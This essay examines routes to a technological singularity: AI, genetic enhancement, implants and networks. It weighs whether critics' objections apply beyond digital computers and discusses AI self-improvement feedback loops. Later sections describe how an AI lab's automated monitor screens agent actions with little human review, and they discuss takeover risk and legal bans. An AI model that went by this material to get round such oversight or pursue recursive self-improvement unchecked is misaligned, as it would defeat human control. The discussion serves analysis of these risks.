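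Physics allows digital computers to become much more efficient. Erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat (the Landauer limit). An ordinary calculation erases many bits, and Takahashi estimates the unavoidable loss at very roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The data centre uses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, 1.5 million times as much. Takahashi concludes that physical law doesn't rule out an affordable machine with the computing power of a brain, but warns that going far beyond humans on conventional digital computers would take a lot of energy. His own figures are more encouraging, because at the limit 10 watts would power the calculations of 1,000 brains. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use even less, though nobody knows when practical ones might exist.

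The speed of light also limits large computers, since signals take time to travel between distant parts. This delay matters little inside one building. Light crosses a kilometre in about three microseconds, so it could do so some 30,000 times in the roughly 100 milliseconds the brain takes to respond to something.

More computing power may achieve less than people expect. Takahashi notes that for many problems the work grows exponentially with size. If a problem with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer 1,000 times as powerful can handle only about ten more variables. This is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence could predict everything its rivals will do. But the same limit applies to brains, so it doesn't stop computers from overtaking them.

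Enough hardware alone doesn't produce a mind either. In 2010 Chalmers thought software was the biggest bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Software progress has turned out to depend on hardware more than this suggests, because researchers now develop much of their software by training neural networks, and faster hardware lets them train larger networks and try more designs.

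## How critics of the singularity treat the digital route as the only one

A critic who concludes from the limits of digital computers that there will be no singularity has to assume that no other route exists. Some critics do assume this, but fewer than their opponents might suspect. Several of the best-known objections have little to do with digital computers and would apply equally to enhanced humans.

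### Where the charge comes from

Vinge came close to making this charge in 1993 when he remarked that people usually imagine an AI project when they speak of creating superhuman intelligence. He meant people in general, including enthusiasts, and was trying to interest researchers in networks and interfaces. His only comment on the critics was that those who doubted machine minds would "have good press" until computers approached the power of the brain. He still allowed for more than one route in his notes for a 2010 talk, where he wrote that people might fairly soon "create (or become)" creatures that surpass humans intellectually in every way.

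Amnon Eden, of a London think tank called the Sapience Project, co-edited a 2013 volume of essays in which proponents and critics of the singularity answered one another. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) concluded that the word "singularity" covers two very different scenarios. In one, software becomes superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the other, people become superintelligent by merging with technology, and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Eden blamed this double meaning for endless confusion. He also complained that critics often attack the plots of films, such as the robot uprising in *The Terminator*, which most serious writers on the singularity reject.

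Eden's examples of writers who confused the two scenarios were a newspaper article and a piece in a technology magazine, so he gave little evidence about scholarly critics. Confusing two scenarios also differs from overlooking one. His division is also incomplete, because a population bred for intelligence fits awkwardly into a scenario about merging with technology, and his view that superintelligence underlies every singularity scenario excludes runaway growth driven by ordinary minds.

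### Objections that apply mainly to machines

*The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves, is one of the best-known critiques. Allen and Greaves described the singularity as the point at which ever smarter machines surpass all human abilities, and argued that it would not arrive by 2045, the date Kurzweil predicted. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they reasoned that a machine as intelligent as a person needs the right software, which engineers could get by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought progress on all three was too slow because of a "complexity brake": the further scientists get in understanding a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step.

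Whether this brake also slows the other routes depends on how much brain science they need. An implant that improved reasoning or gene editing in an adult brain would need a great deal. Choosing embryos needs almost none, because a polygenic score only has to predict intelligence, not explain it. Networks also need little, because they start with people who can already think.

Progress in AI has undermined the argument even as it applies to machines. Allen and Greaves believed that nobody could create the crucial software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, but engineers have since trained very capable AI models without one. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, had replied that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. He was right that understanding was unnecessary, but so far the progress has come from training models,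 not scanning brains. Allen and Greaves had already pointed out that a brain scan is of limited use to someone who doesn't know how the parts behave, and this is still the main obstacle to brain emulation.

In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, the biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb (2015) described the singularity as what people get when they combine exponential growth in digital electronics with exponential growth in brain science, and extrapolate until humans have made themselves obsolete. He wrote that chips would soon hold as many transistors as the brain has neurons, but that a single neuron handles information in far more complex ways than a transistor. He compared this to space travel, where rockets kept improving but astronomers enlarged the known universe even faster, so the goal kept receding.

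The comparison also shows what is wrong with the argument. The complexity of neurons makes a brain harder to copy, but it doesn't raise the standard an AI has to meet to do better physics than a physicist, just as the discovery of distant galaxies didn't move the Moon further away. The argument also doesn't apply to genetic enhancement, since an enhanced person already has the neurons. Loeb's conclusion was modest, and he accepted that simple artificial neurons might make whole professions obsolete and that engineers might eventually build something resembling human intelligence.

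In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", a passage *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2017) quotes with approval. Pinker argued that people can easily imagine futures that never arrive, such as domed cities and commuting by jet pack, and that processing power is not "a pixie dust" that solves every problem. The first argument applies to any route to a singularity, though it only shows that believers need evidence. The second counts against the hope that faster chips alone will produce superintelligence, whether they run a designed program or an emulated brain. It doesn't apply to raising human intelligence genetically, which doesn't require faster neurons.

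In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) expected minds made of silicon to think differently from people. He granted that any universal computer can carry out any computation with unlimited time and memory, but real machines have neither. Engineers who wanted human-like thought would therefore have to use something like brain tissue, and the closer they got to the real thing, the more cost-effective it would be to have a baby instead. This argument counts against copying people in silicon, but it doesn't limit how capable an unfamiliar kind of silicon mind could become, and Kelly expected such minds to exceed people in many particular ways.

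### Objections that apply to people as well

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most developed version of an objection that doesn't depend on digital computers. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), he compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Research on computer chips became about 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI won't remove the difficulty, because it is "a feature of problems, not agents". If so, neither will replacing them with genetically enhanced scientists or a Global Brain.

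But the example of chips is less discouraging than it looks. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling because the industry put far more people and money into research. Thorstad considers that unsustainable, and it probably is for human researchers, but in an intelligence explosion the research itself would supply more and better researchers. Progress could then speed up even as ideas got harder to find. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also doubles the amount of research done in a year. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and infinitely many fit into four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, and the explosion never happens.

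A general objection to the singularity can be much stronger against one route than another. A company can copy an AI researcher as fast as it can obtain chips, whereas an enhanced scientist has to grow up first. If ideas keep getting harder to find, self-improvement through biological enhancement would therefore stall before self-improvement through AI.

Thorstad also criticizes the proportionality thesis, Chalmers's claim that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supported it by comparing Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The same caution applies to embryo selection, where researchers could infer little about the tenth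 round from a good result in the first.

#### What chess ratings show

A related worry is that huge increases in computing power produce only modest increases in ability. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in a series of posts that began with *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (2018), used chess as his example. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a player rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of the time. Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) reproduces his finding that the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithm performance grew exponentially. If designing machines is like chess, self-improvement might also be slow. Felten calculated that if the growth rate of intelligence is proportional only to the logarithm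 of intelligence, its curve is barely steeper than a straight line.

Thorstad cites similar results for Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent over those 50 years, which he finds hard to believe.

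The chess evidence is flawed because the Elo scale is logarithmic. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead means odds of 100 to 1. A program that gains 400 points a decade therefore multiplies its odds against its original version by ten every decade, which is exponential growth. Walsh himself notes that exponential growth on one scale of intelligence is linear on another. The relevant measure for a feedback loop is how much faster each generation of researchers, human or machine, can produce the next, which chess ratings don't measure.

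#### Being intelligent and raising intelligence

Walsh's strongest argument is that believers in the singularity confuse being good at a task with being good at improving one's own intelligence. He wrote that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but that speech recognition had not improved deep learning. He added that people find it far easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general, and that average IQ rose only slowly over the twentieth century.

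Yampolskiy thought this objection was probably Walsh's strongest, but replied that a superintelligent system would by definition also exceed humans at AI research. That is correct, but it leaves open whether an AI just above human level could become superintelligent. Walsh's observation about deep learning is also weaker evidence now that AI helps with AI research. His evidence from human learning counts at least as much against enhancing people as against improving machines.

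In *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang applied the idea of self-improvement to people. He imagined someone with an IQ of 300 who works out how to produce a person with an IQ of 350, and so on. He saw no reason to think that intelligence works this way, since people with IQs of 160 have never raised anyone's from 70 to 100. Despite its title, the essay is as much about enhanced humans as about computers. Embryo selection partly escapes the objection, because it changes which child is born instead of making an existing person more intelligent, and it doesn't require a genius.

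Walsh also warned that a system might improve itself forever but gain little, the case of diminishing returns that Chalmers had allowed for. Yampolskiy answered that some series grow without limit even though their terms shrink, such as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …. That is true, but this sum needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10, so growth without limit need not be an explosion, in a digital system or any other.

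#### Experiments and waiting

Kelly called the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argued that nobody can cure ageing by reading everything already published about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet and a treatment's effects on cells take months or years to appear. Physicists a thousand times more intelligent than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations can help researchers choose which experiments to run, but someone has to check the simulations against reality, which takes as long as the real processes do.

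This is probably the most general objection, since it applies to machines, enhanced people, networks and even runaway growth that ordinary minds might drive. It is much weaker in fields that need few experiments. AI systems proved major theorems in 2026 without physical experiments, and software engineers can test many improvements to a program in minutes. Building chip factories and raising children take longer, so this objection, too, is stronger against some routes than others.

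Kelly's other main argument was that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would rank squirrels above humans on a single scale of intelligence. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If he is right, it is just as meaningless for an enhanced human as for a computer. But even without a single scale, an AI that did better than people at nearly everything would be superintelligent by the usual definition. Chalmers's argument also requires only one ability that amplifies itself. In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, Felten found Kelly unconvincing and thought it almost certain that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence, quite possibly within people's lifetimes.

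Walsh also expected superhuman AI, within 30 or 40 years, and Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence. All three doubt that such machines would set off runaway growth. Their doubts don't depend on the premise that digital computers can't reach superintelligence, and two of the three reject that premise.

### Critics with a wider target

Other critics discuss several routes explicitly. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) challenged claims about robots that swim through the bloodstream, direct communication between minds, and superintelligent beings. He objected to the habit of projecting exponential growth to its logical conclusion, whatever the technology.

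IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* reports an objection that is stronger against implants than against AI. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman pointed out that every brain is different and keeps changing, so the same stimulus never produces exactly the same signals twice. Engineers who want to write thoughts into a brain have to deal with this variation, unlike those who train language models. Regular retuning copes with the changes when an implant only reads signals, but writing thoughts would be harder.

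In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded to Kurzweil's whole forecast of molecular robots, superintelligent AI, uploaded brains and eternal life. He thought that all of this might exist within a century, but that it was less likely than enthusiasts supposed and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty or climate change.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) concentrates on Kurzweil's hope of bringing back the dead. Kurzweil's father died of a heart attack at 57, and by Kurzweil's own account this loss prompted his interest in future technology. He came to think of a person as a "mind file" that nobody has yet backed up. His grief helps explain why he finds the singularity appealing, but it doesn't show that his belief is false. The paper criticizes the idea that particular people could survive digitally, which is neither necessary for an intelligence explosion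 nor the same thing as one.

Landgrebe and Smith argue in their 2026 paper that AI can never match human intelligence. Few other recent critics claim that this is strictly impossible. Their claim is about machines, as the paper's title makes clear, so it doesn't rule out biologists producing more intelligent people.

| Critic | Target | Main argument | Does it count against other routes? |
|---|---|---|---|
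| Pinker | A "coming singularity", not defined further | Imagining a future is no evidence for it, and processing power is not enough | The point about imagination does |
| Allen and Greaves | Machines that outrun all human abilities by 2045 | Brain science gets harder as it advances | Against advanced implants and gene editing, but hardly against embryo selection or networks |
| Loeb | Electronics and brain science making humans obsolete | Neurons are far more complex than transistors | Against emulation and some implants, but not genetic enhancement |
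| Walsh | Machines that redesign themselves and improve exponentially | Being intelligent differs from being able to raise intelligence, and returns diminish | Mostly yes |
| Kelly | A takeover by superhuman AI | Intelligence has many dimensions, and progress needs experiments | Yes, apart from the argument about silicon |
| Felten | Explosive growth in machine intelligence | Exponential inputs may bring only linear gains | Yes, if other kinds of research behave like chess |
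| Thorstad | Self-improving AI that far exceeds humans | Ideas get harder to find, and bottlenecks remain | Mostly yes |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Kurzweil's hope of reviving the dead as software | The hope grew out of grief | No |
| Landgrebe and Smith | AI that matches human intelligence | Nobody can model the mind accurately enough | Against emulation, but not enhanced people |

### When it is reasonable to discuss only machines

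Most of these critics define their target as machine intelligence, which is fine if their conclusions are also about machines. Thorstad carefully notes that people use "singularity hypothesis" in several ways, says that he is interested in the general intelligence of artificial agents, and sets aside weaker claims about economic growth as worth separate consideration. He picks Good's version because it is perhaps the best known. His argument doesn't claim to rule out every kind of singularity, though his title alone might suggest that it does. Walsh likewise adopts his definition "for the purposes of this article".

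Proponents also encouraged the narrow reading. Pinker's remarks appeared in a 2008 special report in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. According to *IEEE on The Singularity* (2008), Glenn Zorpette's introduction to the report said the singularity would begin shortly after engineers build the first computer with greater-than-human intelligence. The report also included Vinge's list of five scenarios, but a contributor who answered the question as the magazine framed it was not inventing a position to attack.

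Later exchanges also focused on AI. When the AI researcher François Chollet attacked the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2017, he described it as starting with a "seed AI" slightly more capable than a human. MIRI, a research institute that had long promoted the idea, set out to test whether his arguments were valid in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which was also about AI. Yampolskiy answered Walsh's six arguments one by one and ended with a list of AI's advantages over people, such as being easy to copy and edit. He did not raise the possibility that people might improve themselves instead.

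Kurzweil (2011) made a better complaint about Allen and Greaves in *Kurzweil responds*, where he wrote that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book, since the only work of his that the article cited was a 2001 essay. Critics should answer the fullest version of a view, and in the book people merge with their technology instead of simply losing to it. But a merger would not have helped Kurzweil much against this objection, because connecting machines to the thinking parts of a brain probably takes more brain science than building an AI.

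Felten defined the singularity narrowly, as a claim about machine intelligence, but supported his doubts with a much broader statement, that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. In the comments below his post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave human population as a counterexample. Its growth rate rose from about 0.001 per cent a year to 1 per cent without any machine intelligence.

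### When the charge is fair

Critics treat the digital route as the only one when they draw conclusions about every singularity from premises about digital computers alone. *Why the Technological Singularity Won't Happen*, a newsletter post written after the 2024 Nobel Prizes, is a clear example. It lists the singularity's supposed assumptions, including that the mind is just a product of the brain, that the brain is "just a clunky digital computer", and that computers which keep doubling in performance will therefore soon be more intelligent than people. The author calls believers a cult, expects the singularity at about the same time as the Rapture, and finds no scientific evidence for the first two assumptions.

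This argument fails even for AI, because a computer doesn't have to resemble a brain to outperform one. It also ignores every route to a singularity that starts with human brains. Those routes would work equally well whether or not brains are digital computers. The omission is odd because the same post describes scientific institutions as artificial general intelligences that have been operating since the 1660s. Anyone who believes that should at least consider whether a network of people could produce a singularity.

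Vinge made a similar slip when he conceded that there might never be a singularity if Penrose or Searle was right about machine minds. Even then, his own biological route would remain open, and the improved humans could design better hardware.

In Vinge's defence, he said only that there "might" be no singularity, and he may have thought the biological route too slow to matter, though he didn't say so. He compared the end of progress he thought would follow to a forecast by the biologist Gunther Stent, and noted that Stent expected the forecast to fail if transhuman intelligence developed. A generation of people far more intelligent than anyone alive today would meet that condition as well as a machine would.

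## What the other routes change about likelihood, timing and risk

Vinge saw the number of routes to superhuman intelligence as another reason to expect it, and Bostrom made the same argument in *Superintelligence*. If one route fails, researchers can try another, so every route would have to fail for a singularity not to happen.

### Routes that fail together

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a singularity, and that genetic enhancement and brain implants have a 10 per cent chance each. If the three chances are independent, the probability that all three routes fail is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 40.5 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 59.5 per cent, 9.5 percentage points more than for AI alone.

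But the chances are not independent, because every route to an intelligence explosion requires that better minds can make minds better still, as the proportionality thesis claims. If this has a 60 per cent chance of being true, and the earlier figures apply only if it is, the chance for AI alone falls to 30 per cent and the two other routes raise the total to 35.7 per cent. Adding more routes could not raise it above 60 per cent.

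The routes share other weak points. A nuclear war could stop all of them, and a stall in chip-making would hold back all but the biological ones. Thorstad's objection that ideas get harder to find applies to every kind of researcher.

An extra route raises the probability of a singularity by the chance that it succeeds when the others fail, so the other routes matter most to people who expect least from digital computers. With the same invented numbers, someone who gives AI a 90 per cent chance should add only about one percentage point for the other two routes. A critic who gives AI no chance should still put the probability of a singularity at 11.4 per cent.

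The example probably overstates how closely the routes are linked. The proportionality thesis could be true of software but false of brains, and its truth for software would be enough for Chalmers's argument. Some failures would even help another route. For example, a ban on AI might move money and talent into biology.

Serious estimates of whether self-improvement would compound are rare. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives some for AI, based on three feedback loops: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chip factories. A loop accelerates if doubling the effort put into it more than doubles what comes out. The paper gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of accelerating by itself and the chip-design loop about 65 per cent. It gives the two together a 75 per cent chance and all three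 90 per cent, leaving aside regulation and war.

The 75 per cent chance that at least one of the first two loops is strong enough by itself reflects an assumption that the loops tend to fail together. If they were independent, the chance would be 82.5 per cent.

### How long one round of improvement takes

The routes differ greatly in how soon one improvement can help produce the next. The first three rows of the table follow Davidson and colleagues.

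| What improves | What one round involves | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | Training a new model | 3 months |
| Chip design | Adapting factories and making a stock of new chips | Many months |
| Chip production | Building new factories | Years |
| Brain implants | Trials in patients, surgery and practice | Years |
| Human genes | Raising a generation of scientists | 25 to 30 years |

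The 49 generations in Chalmers's example would take about 12 years at three months each, compared with 1,225 years for human generations of 25 years. Some software improvements are even faster because developers can adjust a finished model without training a new one.

Short rounds don't help if each achieves less than the last. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that every doubling of research effort yields 1.2 doublings of progress in AI software, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as good does twice as much research. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. At 0.4, each takes nearly three times as long as the one before, so progress slows and the explosion ends. The evidence doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate or slow.

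Even an accelerating loop would eventually reach a limit. Davidson and colleagues guess that better software could have the same effect as multiplying computing power by about ten trillion before it reached that limit. On recent trends, that would produce about four jumps in ability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. Better chip design might add two more.

### How far AI already improves AI

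Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well the company can oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Led" is a level on a scale devised by Epoch AI, and means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

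The 26 per cent describes who does the work, not how much faster it goes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked at speed during 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

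Staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Still, a large gain for each researcher could only double the company's pace. This would be a small-scale case of the problem of weak links, because the parts of the work that AI can't yet speed up, such as waiting for a model to train, take up a growing share of the total time.

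The doubling itself is open to doubt. METR warned that its measure relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't examine the case properly. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish about the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

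An intelligence explosion would also need the pace to keep rising as the models improved, so a single doubling is not enough. According to Infobae, Anthropic's researchers still use their models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Until they do, the people who direct the work may limit how far the pace can rise. That limit could last a long time if the models turned out to be poor at choosing research questions or judging their own results.

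### What would let another route come first

No other route has made progress comparable to AI's. Implants still only restore lost abilities, and children selected as embryos for high predicted intelligence are far too young to do research. This is why many people who accept that other routes are possible expect AI to outpace them. Bostrom thought that biological enhancement could produce at least weak forms of superintelligence, but that machines had much greater potential.

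By rough estimates, AI systems could begin building better successors decades before embryo selection produces new researchers. The Metaculus forecast for the first baby from lab-grown sperm or eggs was 2033. If scientists could start ten rounds of embryo selection then, which is optimistic, the resulting children would begin work as researchers about 30 years later, in 2063. Jack Clark thought it more likely than not that an AI system would be able to train a more powerful successor without human help by the end of 2028. Even if that took 30 years longer, it would still happen before 2063.

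Genetic enhancement could therefore produce a singularity first only if AI stalled for decades. AI might stall because software research yields poor returns and the slower feedback loops in chip design and production are too weak to compensate. Governments could also halt AI development for that long, but they would have to exempt the specialised AI that biologists use to avoid slowing genetic enhancement too.

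A treatment that made adults more intelligent would narrow the gap by removing the wait for children to grow up. Gene editing in adults might do this, as might implants that write to the brain as well as read from it. Neither looks close. AI could speed up research on both, but their earlier arrival would then depend on AI.

### Whether enhanced people would be safer

Eden observed that writers often describe the AI singularity as a dystopia and usually describe the enhancement singularity as a utopia. In the serious versions of the AI scenario, a system that is very good at reaching its goals harms people because those goals take no account of them. Enhanced humans seem safer because they would start out with human concerns.

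In his 1993 essay, Vinge admitted that he had hoped to reach that conclusion about intelligence amplification but could not. He wrote that millions of years of evolution have taught humans to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an amplified person. One of his early readers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a rather sinister elite. Vinge added that even a network that woke up together with all of humanity would seem like a nightmare to some people.

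He was right that human origins don't guarantee kindness. But a mind built from scratch might be gentler only if its builders know how to make it so. People also have long experience of human ambition and some institutions for restraining it. Speed and copying probably matter more than either point. An enhanced child takes two decades to grow up, so other people can see how the first ones turn out before many more are born.

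AI agents multiply much faster than enhanced people. About 30,000 of them were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint. An automated monitor checked every action in advance and blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and only about 50 of them were passed to people. That is very little human attention, but AI still has an advantage over human enhancement, because nobody could check every act of an enhanced person in advance or restore an earlier copy of them after something went wrong.

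These dangers overlap between machines and people. An emulated human would have the competitive instincts that worried Vinge, and its owner could copy it overnight. An indifferent AI on analogue chips would be as dangerous as the same AI on digital ones.

A sinister elite could also emerge without human enhancement. Davidson and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion driven by software alone to begin in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of the AI chips and algorithms. If the explosion also needed new chip designs and factories, more companies and countries would share that power, perhaps including China and the Gulf states.

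### Enhancing people while AI waits

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would enhance human intelligence before building superintelligent AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they called for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, because they expected a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. They suggested making some humans more intelligent during the halt, in the hope that these people could work out how to build a superintelligence safely.

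Under this suggestion, the slowness of enhancement is an advantage because society would have time to notice mistakes. But the halt has to last as long as the enhancement takes. If the rough date of 2063 is about right, governments would have to enforce the halt for almost 40 years, probably while better chips and methods made it easier to violate. A treatment for adults could shorten the wait, but there is no guarantee of one.

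More intelligent scientists could also build dangerous AI sooner. Bostrom considered this in 2014 and thought that enhancement would probably still do more good than harm. He reasoned that researchers can make AI more powerful by trial and error, but that controlling a superintelligence takes foresight because they might not get a chance to correct a serious mistake. His argument is plausible if the enhanced scientists work mainly on control, but much less so if rival governments or companies employ them. Enhancement may also run out of easy gains, as Hanson suspects, before it produces anyone clever enough to solve the control problem.

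### What laws against superintelligence would cover

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law and is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

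Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, define superintelligence mainly by what a system can do, but their wording varies. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes an AI system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower definition from them, which requires the AI to *exceed* humans across most domains. Both definitions also include a system able to disempower humanity.

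Neither wording mentions digital computers, so a superintelligence on analogue chips would be as illegal as one in an ordinary data centre. But both cover only AI, so a population bred for intelligence would fall outside the ban, however far it surpassed present-day humans. So would a network whose superhuman abilities came from people and machines together. A person with an implant is a harder case. The ban would apply to the device if it were superintelligent by itself, but probably not if only the combination were. Regulators already oversee medical implants, and many countries forbid pregnancies with edited embryos, but these laws mostly concern the safety of patients and children.

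The definitions also compare AI with humans without specifying which humans. If enhancement raised the level of human ability used for comparison, an unchanged AI could stop meeting the legal definition of superintelligence.

The difference between matching and exceeding humans matters because machines only as able as ordinary researchers might be enough for runaway growth. Even under the narrower wording, the bill would cover some of these machines, because it also bans any system with a "precursor" trait that could lead to superintelligence. The first of the six listed traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this would outlaw systems already in use, since the sponsors said that today's models can automate such research. The figures from Anthropic and METR support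 that reading. Casar has since proposed a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI, which would target the feedback loop more directly, but only in machines.

An earlier Senate bill depends more on the hardware. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced, would make developers submit advanced AI systems to government testing. It describes AI as technology that enables "a device or software", which includes non-digital machines but not enhanced people. However, a system counts as advanced only if its training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, according to CongressDocket, a website that summarises bills. Digital computers perform these operations, but neurons learning in a dish don't, and an emulation copied from a finished brain might need very little training. The Secretary of Energy could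 propose a different threshold, but Congress would have to approve it.
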